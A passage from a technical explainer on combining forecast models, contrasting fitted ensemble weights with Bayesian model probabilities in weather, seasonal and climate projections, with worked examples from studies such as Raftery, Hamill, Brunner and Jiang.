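Raftery and colleagues first present BMA for statistical models, where a model's weight is the probability that it is "correct given the training data". When they turn to weather forecasts, they define the weight as the probability that a given forecast is the best one. This second definition applies to one forecast at a time rather than to a model across all of the data. The first definition would hardly make sense for the Washington ensemble, because all five members came from the same model.

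The fitting procedure uses the second definition. For each place and day, it calculates zₖ, which Raftery and colleagues describe as the probability that forecast k was best in that case. A different member can therefore be best in each case. A member's final weight is the average of its zₖ over the training cases. Minka pointed out that under BMA in the strict sense, one model would have to account for every case.

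Suppose that models A and B have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree. On 60 of 100 days A's forecast is exact and B's is 3 degrees off, and on the other 40 days B's is exact and A's is 3 degrees off. The weights that maximize the likelihood are about 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, close to the share of days on which each was better. Bayes' rule applied to the models themselves instead multiplies the odds by 90 each day in favour of the more accurate model. A was better on 20 more days than B, so the odds in favour of A exceed 10³⁹ to one. A therefore has a weight of about 60 percent but a practically 100 percent probability of being the correct model, even though it was badly wrong on 40 days.

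The Packwood figures show the same gap. Suppose the 25 training days were equivalent to 300 independent cases, with bell-curve errors of about 3.1 kelvins. AVN's typical error was 3.11 kelvins and ETA's was 3.17. That small difference would make AVN about 350 times as probable as ETA. AVN's probability would be more than 99 percent, but its fitted weight was 0.38.

Model probabilities and fitted weights also change differently after a new observation. The expectation step uses the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, with the weights as priors. If the weights were model probabilities, the Packwood observation would reduce AVN's from 38 percent to 2 percent, and the next forecast would have to start from 2 percent. In the fitted mixture, the 2 percent is averaged with the values from all the other places and days in the window, so AVN's weight hardly changes.

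A member's fitted weight also depends on which other members are in the ensemble. NGM had the third-smallest error in training but the lowest weight, 0.03, because its forecasts had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with those of AVN and ETA and so added little. NOGAPS had the largest error but more than twice NGM's weight, because it resembled the others less. In Bayes' rule, by contrast, the ratio of two models' probabilities depends only on their priors and likelihoods, so adding or removing a third model does not change it.

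A member's weight can also differ from the share of cases in which it came closest. NGM was closest at Packwood, but the expectation step gave it only a 6 percent probability of having been best, because its weight was already low and ETA and GEM were nearly as close. Yao reports a theorem that a stacking weight is approximately the probability that the model fits a case better than any other, provided that in most cases the best model fits better by a clear margin. The Washington members usually differed by less than their typical error, so their weights are only a rough guide to how often each was closest.

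The interpretation matters when someone wants to drop a member. Raftery and colleagues suggest considering removing members with consistently low weights. When they removed NGM, the typical error changed from 2.94 to 2.93 kelvins, and the 90 percent intervals kept the same width and coverage. The university dropped NGM in August 2000. Yao advises against discarding models with small weights, because a model that is poor overall may still be the best in a few situations. These views are compatible if one tests the smaller ensemble before adopting it. Raftery and colleagues also warn that a member with little value for forecasting temperature may be useful for another quantity.

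Other researchers make the distinction more clearly. Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting (2010), in *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members*, call the "most skillful" member a heuristic interpretation and compare it with forecasters picking one or a few favourites from the available models. Unger and O'Lenic (2008), at the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, describe some members as more likely to be closest "for a given case". *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) also separates forecast combination from model averaging. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) still uses the older wording, describing the weights of the 2005 method as "estimated posterior model probabilities".

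### Regression on the mean and spread

Forecasters can calibrate an ensemble without giving its members any weights or probabilities at all. One popular method fits a single bell curve to the temperature, using only the ensemble's average m and standard deviation s:

mean = a + b × m

variance = c + d × s²

The forecaster chooses a, b, c and d to give the best log score or CRPS on past cases. One name for this method is non-homogeneous Gaussian regression, where "non-homogeneous" means that the width of the curve can change from day to day.

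The record of past forecasts shows how well the spread predicts the error. According to *Exploring ensemble forecast calibration issues using reforecast data sets*, a presentation on ECMWF's forecasts, c is near zero and d is near one if the spread is a good guide to the error. If the spread is uninformative, d is near zero, and ordinary regression on the average does just as well. The presentation also cites a comparison by Wilks and Hamill in which this method was the best of the common methods for surface temperature.

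In the five-model example, the average was 29 degrees and the standard deviation 2.9. Suppose the record gives a = 2, b = 0.9, c = 3 and d = 0.5. The calibrated curve is then centred on 28.1 degrees with a standard deviation of 2.7, and the chance of passing 30 degrees is 24 percent. If the average were the same but the five forecasts had a standard deviation of 1 degree, the chance would be 15 percent. The spread affects the probability of the event only through numbers that the forecaster estimated from past errors.

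The regression was well calibrated without using the models' names, so good calibration, like a flat rank histogram, is not evidence that a method has found the probabilities of the models. The Washington mixture was also well calibrated, which supports its event probabilities but not interpreting its weights as model probabilities.

If the members have equal weights, the variance of the fitted mixture is the variance of the corrected forecasts plus σ², which corresponds to fixing d at one in the regression and estimating only c. Jewson (2004), in *Probabilistic forecasting of temperature*, objected to an early version of Raftery's method on these grounds. The single parameter σ has to control the average level of uncertainty, how much that level varies from day to day, and how smooth the distribution is. The mixture can't correct an ensemble whose spread is already too large, because σ²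 can only add to it.

Experiments with artificial data partly support this objection. Raftery and colleagues simulated an ensemble whose members had twice the standard deviation they should have had. The raw ensemble's range contained 91 percent of the observations instead of 66.7 percent. The mixture's intervals contained 72 percent, so they were still too wide. The improvement came mainly from the regression lines, which pulled the members closer together. When the simulated ensemble was too narrow, as most real ones are, the mixture's intervals contained 68 percent.

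Jewson also complained that the method does not pull the ensemble average towards the long-run average, but the 2005 version does this with its slopes bₖ. The mixture can have two peaks when the members form two groups, as at Packwood, while the regression always gives a single bell curve. Jewson suspects that modelling unusual shapes, and even using the spread, may bring little benefit, and recommends comparing any elaborate method with simple regression.

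### Unequal weights for identical members

Exchangeable members, such as runs of one model from randomly varied starting states, should have equal weights. They make a good test of fitted weights, because any large differences between their weights must be due to chance.

Wilson, Beauregard and colleagues, in *Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System*, applied the fitted mixture to a Canadian ensemble. They estimated 16 weights and a width from 25 to 80 days of data. On any given day, most members typically had a weight of zero, a few had most of the total weight, and those few changed from day to day. Hamill (2006), in *Comments on "Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts"*, asked why one would discard so many members, and why a member should be useful one day and worthless the next.

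Hamill used forecasts for every day since 1979, all produced by the same 1998 version of an American model. Hamill tested four-day forecasts of the temperature about 1.5 kilometres above Montreal, keeping 14 ensemble members whose errors should have the same distribution. The correct weight for each member was therefore known in advance to be one fourteenth. The skill score in the table is zero for a forecast based only on the usual climate and one for a perfect forecast.

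| Training data | Skill with fitted weights | Skill with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Previous 40 days | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 22 years | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Weights fitted to 40 days of data were very unequal and made the forecasts worse, but weights fitted to 22 years stayed nearly equal and did not make the forecasts worse. Hamill also tracked the fit as expectation-maximization ran. On the 40-day sets, each further improvement on the training cases came with a worse fit to new cases, the typical sign of overfitting.

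Similar forecasts make the problem worse. If two members almost always agree, the mixture and its likelihood are nearly the same whether their weights are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or a half each, so a few unusual days can determine the fitted weights. Hamill suggests making each weight inversely proportional to the member's mean squared error, which ignores the correlations between members. For the five members at Packwood, this rule would give weights between 0.17 and 0.22, compared with fitted weights from 0.03 to 0.38.

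Fraley and colleagues require exchangeable members to share one weight. They combined eight forecasts, each using a different global model for its starting state, with 80 exchangeable forecasts from another system. Giving those 80 a single weight reduced the number of weights from 88 to nine. They tested the method on 24-hour temperature forecasts for 2007 at 590 weather stations, using the previous 30 days for training.

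When Fraley and colleagues deliberately ignored exchangeability and fitted all 88 weights separately, the weights of the 80 exchangeable members fluctuated widely. But the sum of those 80 weights barely changed, and neither did the quality of the forecasts. Hamill's fitted weights, however, made the forecasts worse. The results probably differ because of the amount of data. Fraley and colleagues had about 470 observations a day, or some 14,000 in each training window, while Hamill had 40 cases from one location. Both studies show that a fitted weight can be mostly noise, but in the larger data set the noise cancelled out across the 80 members.

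The combination also shows that adding a weaker ensemble can improve the forecast after calibration. The eight forecasts did better alone than with the other 80 before calibration, but afterwards the combined ensemble did better than either part.

### How long the record must be

Seasonal forecasters have much less data than next-day forecasters, since each year supplies only one winter. In *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting*, Higgins, Du and Smith (2016) studied how this shortage affects fitted weights. They used an artificial system that could supply as many past cases as they wanted, so they could compare short records with very long ones.

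The system is a simple chaotic equation from population biology:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ e^{3(1 − xₜ)}

Higgins and colleagues built four imperfect models of a population that grows rapidly when small and collapses when large. One replaces the exponential with a polynomial with rounded coefficients. Another approximates the logarithm of x with a shorter polynomial, and a third uses a sum of ten pairs of waves. The fourth has the correct form but a small error in a constant. Each model is accurate for some values of x and poor for others, so a combination can be better than any one alone.

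They followed the design of ENSEMBLES, a European project that ran seven seasonal forecasting models nine times each. Every forecast started from a noisy observation, and each model produced nine runs from slightly different starting values. To obtain a probability distribution, they put a bell curve around each run and added up the nine curves. They then blended the result with the system's long-run distribution, which plays the part of the usual climate:

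p = α × p(model) + (1 − α) × p(climate)

Higgins and colleagues had to use the record to estimate the width of the bell curves and the blending factor α for each model and forecast length, and then the weights of the four models. To find the weights, they combined the best model with the second best, added the third to that mixture, and then the fourth.

The fitting was repeated with 512 records of 2,048 cases each and 512 records of 40 cases each, and the results were tested on 2,048 new cases. The longer records gave nearly the same weights every time. Some of the bell-curve widths varied, but only where the exact value made little difference to the score. With 40 cases, the widths, blending factors and weights all varied greatly between records, and models with useful information often received a weight of zero.

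The chance that a model that is clearly the best in 5 percent of cases is never the best in 40 independent cases is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. A forecaster with such a record has no reason to give the model any weight. In 2,048 independent cases, the model would practically always be the best at least once. Real fitting is harder, because it is often unclear which model was best in a case.

Higgins and colleagues measured the losses in bits, using a log score with base 2. A forecast system that loses one bit gives the outcomes half as much probability, on a geometric average. Forecasts from a single model typically lost between half a bit and two bits when fitted to 40 cases instead of 2,048, so they gave the outcomes between 71 and 25 percent as much probability. At long range, some did worse than the long-run distribution alone. Setting α to zero gives the long-run distribution, so a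 correct α would prevent this, but fitting to short records often gave a wrong α.

These losses arose before any weighting, and combining the four models recovered some of them. With short records, the combination usually beat the model that seemed best, partly because 40 cases are too few to identify the best one reliably. But it did not always beat the best single model fitted to a long record, especially at longer range.

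Individual cases can distort a short record. A poor model may by chance place one run close to an outcome that all the others missed, and so receive too much weight. Or an outcome may lie far from every run, which makes the fitted curves too wide or gives too much weight to the long-run distribution. Higgins and colleagues see no statistical way to correct these distortions. They suggest running many more than nine forecasts per model for past cases, which would show whether a miss was due to the model or to having too few runs. They also suggest studying where each model departs from the real system and improving it there.

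A one-variable equation is much simpler than the atmosphere, and Higgins and colleagues do not claim that the losses would be the same size in real forecasting. But seasonal forecasting is also short of data. Its archives usually cover less than 40 years, and seasonal models can go wrong in far more ways than these four models can.

### Equal weights and longer records

Economists call the finding that equal weights sometimes beat more sophisticated ones the "forecast combination puzzle", as *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) notes. The results of Hamill and of Higgins and colleagues suggest that estimation error is part of the explanation. Equal weights are probably not the best possible, but they avoid this error because they don't have to be estimated. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* quotes a study that found "only a very modest case"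 for anything other than equal weighting.

A compromise is to start from equal weights and let the record change them gradually. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) does this with a prior distribution that can give all forecasters equal weight when there is no record. Such a prior works roughly like adding imaginary past cases to the record. Suppose there are five models and 40 real cases, and the prior adds 20 imaginary cases, four for each model. A model that was never the best in the real cases gets a weight of 4/60, or about 7 percent, instead of zero. With 2,048 real cases, it would get about 0.2 percent.

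The same idea helps when different models are good in different conditions. A forecaster might want separate weights for winter and summer, or for the coast and the mountains, but dividing the record leaves fewer cases for fitting each set. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) lets the weights vary with the conditions but pulls each set towards the overall average, most strongly where there are few cases. These weights differ even more clearly from model probabilities, because one model can have a weight of 0.7 in winter and 0.2 in summer.

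Forecasters can also lengthen the record with reforecasts, which some centres produce by running the current model from the starting states of past dates. This takes a great deal of computing time, but it gives decades of forecasts from a single model. Waiting for more forecasts to accumulate is not enough, because centres keep changing their models and old forecasts come from models no longer in use. The Washington ensemble changed several times a year, which was one reason for the 25-day window.

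Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008) found that short-range temperature forecasts do not need a large training set, while rainfall and longer-range temperature forecasts benefit from one. In their comparison, a calibrated American model from 1998 had more skill than the uncalibrated ECMWF model of 2005. Once they had calibrated both, the ECMWF model did much better, and a combination of the two did better still.

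Reforecasting can add only a limited number of years to the record of seasonal forecasts. The observations used to start the forecasts were very different before satellites, so a model's reforecasts of earlier winters are a poor guide to how well it would do today.

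## Weighting climate models before the outcome is known

Seasonal forecasters can test their weights on a few dozen past winters, but climate scientists have no such record for 2100. They instead weight models by how well each one reproduces the recent past, and hope that the same models will also predict the future best.

Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, explains why a model that is accurate today may not be accurate in a future climate. A cloud formula that works well now may become inaccurate in a warmer climate, and processes that are weak now, such as feedbacks from the carbon cycle, may become strong. It is also unclear which model is best today, because the ranking depends on the quantity, the region and the measure of error.

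### Past accuracy and future warming

Researchers can check whether an observation is relevant to a projection by comparing the models with one another. If models that simulate the observed quantity differently also project different futures, the observation may help researchers choose between those projections. If there is no such relationship, weighting the models by how well they match the observation mostly adds random variation.

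Knutti and colleagues found few such relationships in CMIP3. For the globe as a whole, a model's present temperature errors had almost no correlation with its projected warming, so they also looked at each grid cell. On land the correlation exceeded 0.4 in only a few places, and the overall pattern of correlations looked much like chance. They also ranked 22 models by their accuracy on 37 observed quantities and kept the best 11. The future precipitation projections of these 11 differed almost as much as those of 11 models picked at random.

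The rate of past warming is more informative. According to *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming*, the warming trend from 1970 to 2014 correlates well with projected warming across the CMIP6 models. This makes physical sense, since a model that responds strongly to greenhouse gases should already have warmed faster. But a trend over a few decades also depends on chance. *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020) found that trends differ about as much between runs of a single model as between different models.

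Modelling groups may also have built their models using the same observations that are later used to weight them. Knutti and colleagues warn that this risks counting the same information twice. *#NotAllModels*, a 2021 post by Gavin Schmidt on the blog RealClimate, gives the example of CESM2, a model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. CESM2 responds unusually strongly to carbon dioxide, but its builders tuned it towards the observed warming, so its agreement with that warming is weak evidence that the strong response is right. A model can reproduce past warming for the wrong reasons, for example if too much cooling from air pollution offsets too much warming from greenhouse gases.

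### Weighting by performance and independence

Brunner and colleagues weighted 33 CMIP6 models by how close each one is to the observations and how far it is from the other models. The weight of model i is

wᵢ ∝ exp[−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²] / (1 + Σⱼ exp[−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²])

where Dᵢ is the model's distance from the observations, Sᵢⱼ is its distance from model j, and the sum runs over all the other models. Dividing each result by the total makes the weights add up to one.

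Both distances come from maps of the climate from 1980 to 2014. Half of Dᵢ measures errors in the warming trend. The other half measures errors in average temperature, average air pressure at sea level, and the year-to-year variability of each. Using five maps makes it less likely that a model gets a high weight through one lucky match. Brunner and colleagues subtracted the global average from the maps of average temperature and pressure, because a model that is too warm overall does not tend to project more or less warming. They kept the global average when measuring the distance between models, because a shared offset is a sign of shared code.

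The parameter σ_D sets how strongly the weights favour accurate models. The numerator is 0.37 for a model at a distance of σ_D from the observations, and 0.018 for a model twice as far away. Halving σ_D would therefore cut the first model's numerator to 0.018. The most accurate models would receive a larger share of the total weight, but the ranking of models by accuracy would stay the same.

The parameter σ_S sets how similar two models must be to count as copies. If a model has one exact copy and is far from all the others, its denominator is 2, so each copy gets half the weight it would get alone, as identical models should. If σ_S is very small, even closely related models count as independent and every denominator is about 1. If it is very large, all the models count as copies of each other and every denominator is about 33. The independence part has no effect in either case, because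 the denominators are all about equal. Brunner and colleagues chose a σ_S of 0.54 by looking at repeated runs of the same model, which should count as copies.

### Tests in which a model stands in for the real climate

There are no observations of the future with which to choose σ_D, so Brunner and colleagues used a perfect model test, in which one model plays the part of the real climate:

1. Take one model out of the ensemble and treat its simulation of 1980–2014 as the observations.
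2. Weight the remaining models by comparing them with these observations.
3. Compare the weighted projection with the future that the removed model simulates.
4. Repeat this with every other model in turn.

A strong weighting gives narrow projections, which may miss the outcome too often. Brunner and colleagues chose the smallest σ_D for which the futures of 80 percent of the stand-ins fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the weighted projections. The average σ_D over two emissions scenarios and two periods was 0.43.

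They then tested the complete method with 27 models from CMIP5, the previous generation, as stand-ins. Each time, they left out the CMIP6 models most closely related to the stand-in. Weighting improved the CRPS by 12 to 22 percent in the median case, depending on the scenario and period. It made the projection worse in about 15 percent of cases, by up to about 25 percent. The worst case was MIROC-ESM under high emissions. Weights based on its simulated past lowered the projected warming, but MIROC-ESM later warmed more than the unweighted average.

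Weighting often helped most when the model standing in for the real climate differed greatly from the rest of the ensemble. The real climate probably differs less from the models, partly because groups tune their models towards it, so weighting may improve real projections less.

The test also assumes the same-population reading, in which the real climate is related to the models as they are related to one another. If every model lacks some feedback, so does every stand-in, and the test cannot detect the resulting error. The 15 percent is therefore the risk of harm among simulated climates, and the risk for the real climate could be higher.

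Weighting the models with real observations lowered the projected warming. In a very high-emissions scenario, the average warming from 1995–2014 to 2081–2100 fell from 4.1 to 3.7 degrees, with a 66 percent range of 3.1 to 4.6. In a low-emissions scenario, it fell by 0.1 degrees, to 1.0. GFDL-ESM4 received the highest weight, 0.13, which is about four times an equal share, and three models received about 0.001 each. Independence affected most models' weights less than accuracy did, but it more than doubled the weight of MIROC6, which resembles few others.

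### Models that warm too fast

Weighting lowered the projections because several CMIP6 models warm faster than the observations support. The IPCC's 2021 report used several lines of evidence, including past climates, to estimate a climate sensitivity of 3 degrees, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 and a very likely range of 2 to 5. Schmidt counted 50 CMIP6 models, of which 23 were in the likely range, 40 were in the very likely range, and 8 were above 5 degrees.

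The share of ensemble members with a sensitivity above 5 degrees is therefore 16 percent. If the very likely range is a central 90 percent interval, the probability of a sensitivity that high is about 5 percent. In CMIP5 the models' sensitivities ran from 2.1 to 4.6 degrees, which happened to be close to the range scientists considered reasonable. Schmidt notes that treating all models equally made little practical difference then, even though it was no better justified.

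Most of the eight models come from respected groups, including the British Hadley Centre, and simulate today's average climate very well, so checking them against maps of the present climate would not have exposed the problem. The evidence against them comes from the observed rate of warming and from climates of the distant past.

For its temperature projections, the IPCC screened the models for agreement with observed warming and gave less weight to those whose sensitivity was outside the assessed range. It still used the fast-warming models to map how rainfall and heat change once the world has warmed by a given amount, such as 2 degrees. A model can be useful for these maps even if it reaches 2 degrees decades too early.

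The same model can have little weight for one question and full weight for another. This makes sense if the weight measures how useful the model is for each question, but not if it is the probability that the model is correct.

Schmidt also objects to the claim that the CMIP6 models "run hot", because only some of them do. Researchers who choose their own models may still include too many hot ones. Humphrey, Merrifield and Knutti (2023), in *Is your ensemble of CMIP6 models consistent with IPCC AR6?*, therefore offer weights that depend only on which CMIP6 models someone has selected.

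Discounting fast-warming models does not always improve a projection. In *To What Extent Does Discounting 'Hot' Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill*, McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu (2024) answer "It depends" and warn that weighting models by temperature alone can give unreliable projections.

### Jiang, Shi and Raftery's weights

Jiang and colleagues, whose study appeared in August 2026, do weight by temperature alone. They wanted to replace the IPCC's expert judgement with a procedure that others can reproduce and test. Their target is the warming caused by each additional 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt) of carbon dioxide. This is convenient for projections because global temperature rises almost in proportion to the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted. They proceed as follows:

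1. For each of 37 CMIP6 models, fit a straight line to the simulated global temperature against cumulative emissions, using up to four emissions scenarios. The slope is the model's warming per 1,000 Gt.
2. Keep each line fixed and compare it with the nine observed yearly temperatures from 2016 to 2024. Calculate the residual variance, which is the mean squared error after allowing for errors that carry over from one year to the next.
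3. Weight each model by its residual variance to the power of −9/2, and divide by the total.
4. Average the slopes with these weights, and combine the result with 1,000 simulated paths of future emissions.

The exponent in the third step comes from Bayes' rule. With equal priors, the rule weights each model in proportion to the probability of the nine temperatures under that model. If errors follow a bell curve whose width is set to fit those temperatures best, this probability is proportional to the residual variance raised to the power of −9/2. Jiang and colleagues call the resulting weights posterior model probabilities.

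GISS-E2-1-G had a weight of 0.11, followed by FIO-ESM-2-0 with 0.10 and MCM-UA-1-0 with 0.09. Seven models had almost no weight. The models with high weights tended to have slopes near the middle of the ensemble.

| | Jiang and colleagues | IPCC (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per 1,000 Gt of CO₂ (°C) | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Standard deviation | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Interval that Jiang and colleagues give as 90% | 0.37 to 0.79 | 0.27 to 0.63 |
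| 90% interval calculated from the standard deviation | 0.37 to 0.79 | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Median projection for 2100 (°C) | 2.67 | 2.39 |
| 90% interval for 2100 | 2.12 to 3.34 | 1.73 to 3.16 |

The two intervals in the third row are not comparable because the IPCC's extends one standard deviation on either side of the mean, which for a bell curve covers about 68 percent, not 90. With the same mean and standard deviation, a 90 percent interval would run from 0.15 to 0.75. This correction supports Jiang and colleagues' statement that their estimate is less uncertain, whereas the uncorrected intervals would suggest it is more uncertain.

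Jiang and colleagues calculated the IPCC's column by putting the IPCC's estimate of the warming per 1,000 Gt into their own temperature formula, so both projections for 2100 use the same emissions. The weighted models give about 0.3 degrees more warming, but the intervals largely overlap. About 43 percent of the variance in the weighted projection comes from uncertainty about the parameters (mainly the slope), 36 percent from future emissions and 21 percent from year-to-year variation.

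### What nine temperatures can support

Weighting the models on observations from 2016 to 2024 largely avoids counting the same evidence twice. CMIP6's simulations of the past end in 2014, and Watson-Parris and colleagues point out that the groups that built and tuned these models did not have later observations.

However, the weights are very sensitive to small differences in residual variance. If one model's residual variance is 20 percent larger than a rival's, its weight is 0.44 times the rival's (1.2 to the power of −4.5). A model with twice the residual variance of GISS-E2-1-G has a weight of only 0.005. A model can thus get almost no weight because its typical error over nine years was about 40 percent larger than the best model's.

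A single year can make this much difference. Suppose one model misses by 0.10 degrees in each of the nine years, and a rival misses by the same amount in eight years but by 0.17 degrees in the ninth. Ignoring any carry-over between years, the rival's residual variance is 21 percent larger, so its weight is 0.42 times the first model's. Knutti and colleagues put the effect of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, on global temperature at about 0.1 degrees. One El Niño year could therefore shift weight towards models whose lines happen to be warmer.

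The nine temperatures also provide little information about the slopes, which matter most for 2100. At about 40 Gt a year, emissions between 2016 and 2024 total about 320 Gt. Over that period, a slope difference of 0.13 degrees per 1,000 Gt, the standard deviation of the final estimate, would move two models' temperatures apart by only 0.04 degrees. Most of the difference in the weights must therefore come from how high each line lies and how its errors carry over from year to year.

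The weights also depend on chance in the simulations. When Jiang and colleagues used all 51 runs instead of one random run per model, and averaged the weights within each model, the weight of GISS-E2-1-G fell from 0.11 to 0.06, and FIO-ESM-2-0 received the highest weight. The final estimate hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.59 degrees per 1,000 Gt, and the median for 2100 went from 2.67 to 2.68. The projection is more robust than the individual weights, which is a good reason not to read those weights as the probabilities that particular models are correct.

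Jiang and colleagues avoided counting repeated runs as separate models, but they did not adjust for similarity between models. Of the 37 models, 23 share a family name with at least one other. For example, CanESM5 and CanESM5-CanOE each have a prior probability of 1/37, although Brunner and colleagues found the two practically indistinguishable. A shared name does not prove dependence, and Brunner and colleagues rate both MIROC models as very independent. But without an adjustment, a group that submits two versions of a model gets twice the prior probability of a group that submits one.

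In the first of two tests of their method, Jiang and colleagues used the weights from 2016–2024 to reconstruct global temperature from 1961 to 2014, and most of the observations fell within the intervals. This is a useful check on the combined slope, because emissions were much larger over that half-century than in 2016–2024. But the modelling groups already knew these temperatures when they built their models.

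For the other test, Jiang and colleagues pretended that the record ended in 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021 and forecast the remaining years to 2024. The forecasts followed the observations well, and the intervals were about the right width. The models' builders did not have the data used in this test, but it covers only six different years, and forecasts of six years or less depend little on the slope.

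Both tests support the claim that the combined method gives reasonable intervals for global temperature over the periods tested. They do not show that the weights improved the method, because neither test compares the weighted forecasts with equally weighted ones. A combination of 37 equally weighted models might also have passed.

The comparison with Brunner and colleagues suggests caution. Their weights lowered the projected warming relative to the unweighted CMIP6 models, while Jiang and colleagues report that theirs raised it, although both methods weight models by observations and draw on many of the same models. GFDL-ESM4 had the highest weight in the earlier study but is not among the five leading models that Jiang and colleagues name. The two studies used different years, quantities and formulas, and none of these choices follows from the observations.

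### When wrong weights do worse than equal ones

In *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections* (2010), Weigel, Knutti and colleagues compared the possible gain from good weights with the possible loss from bad ones. They used a simple artificial system with two models, in which they knew the best weights.

For example, suppose models A and B have independent errors with mean zero, and their mean squared errors are 1 and 2. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the weighted average has a mean squared error of w² + 2(1 − w)².

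| Weight of A | Weight of B | Mean squared error | Change from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | −11% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.00 | +33% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +33% |

The best weights reduce the error by 11 percent, but giving the larger weight to the worse model increases it by 33 percent. Someone who always gives two thirds of the weight to the model that seems better must therefore be right more than three quarters of the time to gain on average. Giving all the weight to A also increases the error by 33 percent, even though A is the better model.

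The risk is greater when internal variability is large. Suppose independent chance variation adds 3 to the mean squared error of each model's run, making the errors 4 and 5. Compared with equal weights, the best possible weights now reduce the error by only about 1 percent, while the previously ideal weights of two thirds for A and one third for B increase it by about 4 percent.

The same danger appears in real seasonal forecasts. Weigel describes combining 40 years of past summer temperature forecasts from two systems, one from ECMWF and one from the British Met Office. Weights fitted to all 40 years did better than equal weights, but weights fitted to fewer than 20 years did worse. Those forecasts were made only a month ahead, so each year provided a new test of the kind of forecast the weights were for. The nine years behind Jiang and colleagues' weights provide no test of a forecast for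 2100.

Weigel concludes that equal weights may be the safer and more transparent choice for many climate applications, unless what scientists observe is clearly related to what they want to predict. The perfect model tests support weighting in at least one such case, since the past warming trend is related to future warming and the weights helped more often than they hurt. The tests also used a σ_D chosen to avoid overconfidence. But the result applies to global temperature with that set of maps, and does not justify weighting in general.

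### Where weighting stands in 2026

The IPCC found no universal and robust method for evaluating and weighting ensembles, as it explained in a box in its 2021 chapter on future climate. Manski quotes this finding in arguing against weighting. The finding is compatible with the IPCC's screening of models for global temperature, because observed warming is directly relevant there. Watson-Parris and colleagues reported in October 2026 that robust constraints on rainfall, winds and extreme weather are still hard to find, and that there is no general consensus on how to use present observations to constrain projections.

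Part of the difficulty is deciding how much weight a model should get for a given accuracy. Knutti (2017) observes that it is easy to measure the difference between simulated and observed rainfall, but nobody has agreed on how to turn this into a measure of a model's quality for projections. Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2026), in *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*, point out that formulas based on the sum of a model's squared errors all rank the models in the same order and differ only in how far apart they set the weights. For a model at distance σ_D from the observations, a 20 percent larger squared distance reduces the performance part of Brunner and colleagues' weight by 18 percent. A 20 percent increase in residual variance reduces Jiang and colleagues' weight by 56 percent.

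Grusdt and colleagues also warn that climate scientists use the name "Bayesian model averaging" for two different methods. One weights each model by its own fit to the data, as Jiang and colleagues do. The other finds the weights that bring the average of all the models closest to the observations. This second method accounts for similar models automatically, because adding a copy of a model can't improve the average's fit.

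Looking for the best weighted average can also make projections too certain before any data come in. Grusdt and colleagues illustrate this with 38 artificial models. A prior meant to express ignorance gives all possible sets of weights equal probability. Most of these sets are fairly even, so the weighted averages cluster around the ensemble's mean, and their standard deviation is only about a sixth of the models'. A prior that favours less even weights raises the ratio to about 70 percent. The projected uncertainty can therefore depend heavily on the choice of prior.

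New observations may help more than new formulas. Watson-Parris and colleagues estimated how much observations from the decade after 2014 reveal about warming by 2050. They used a simple climate model with two unknowns, climate sensitivity and the strength of the cooling from aerosols (small particles, many of them from pollution). Instead of real observations, they used temperatures simulated by a full climate model, NorESM2-LM, so they knew the right answer.

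A high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling fitted temperatures up to 2014 about as well as a low sensitivity with weak cooling, and the plausible values for warming by 2050 covered almost a full degree. Adding the years 2015 to 2025 cut the variance by about half and moved the estimate towards the right answer. Nearly all the new information came from how much warmer the decade was than earlier years. The trend within the decade was too noisy to help.

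This idealized experiment treated one model as the truth and narrowed the range of future warming without ranking any models. Watson-Parris and colleagues warn that a single number such as the warming since 2014 "cannot reliably rank models", because chance also affects it. Their benchmark for climate models uses it to identify models inconsistent with the observed warming. Models that score better against the observations since 2015 may also make better projections for 2050, but they consider this a hypothesis to test as more years of data arrive.

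## Forecasting without a physical model

Economists, epidemiologists and technology forecasters also combine models, but without equations as reliable as those for the motion of air. Whether they can use fitted weights and model probabilities depends on what physics contributes to weighting and whether something else can contribute the same.

### What physics contributes

A physical model predicts many quantities, and forecasters can test many of those predictions now. A climate model built to project temperature also simulates winds, rainfall, sea ice and the cooling after a volcanic eruption. Many of these tests are irrelevant to future warming, but researchers can search for the ones that matter. An economist's equation for growth may predict only growth, so each quarter provides just one test.

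Physical laws also give some reason to trust a model in untested conditions. Conservation of energy will hold in 2100 as it does today. There is less reason to trust a cloud formula in such conditions if its constants come from the present climate, and less still to trust most economic regularities. The link between unemployment and inflation, for example, can change when a central bank changes its policy.

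Physical models differ in assumptions that researchers can identify. If two models disagree about warming because one mixes dry air into its clouds faster, cloud measurements can help resolve the disagreement. But when two experts put the chance of a war at 10 and 70 percent and cannot explain the difference, nobody knows which measurements would help.

### Weather models learned from data

A learned weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict how one state of the atmosphere follows another. It does not solve the equations of motion. ECMWF has run one, the AIFS, alongside its physical model since 25 February 2025, and added an ensemble version on 1 July 2025. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that both versions are better than their physical counterparts for most quantities, with errors typically 5 to 15 percent lower in forecasts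 several days ahead. The AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better, but underestimates their strength. In an earlier newsletter, ECMWF reported improvements of up to 25 percent for the ensemble version, though some forecasts high in the atmosphere were worse.

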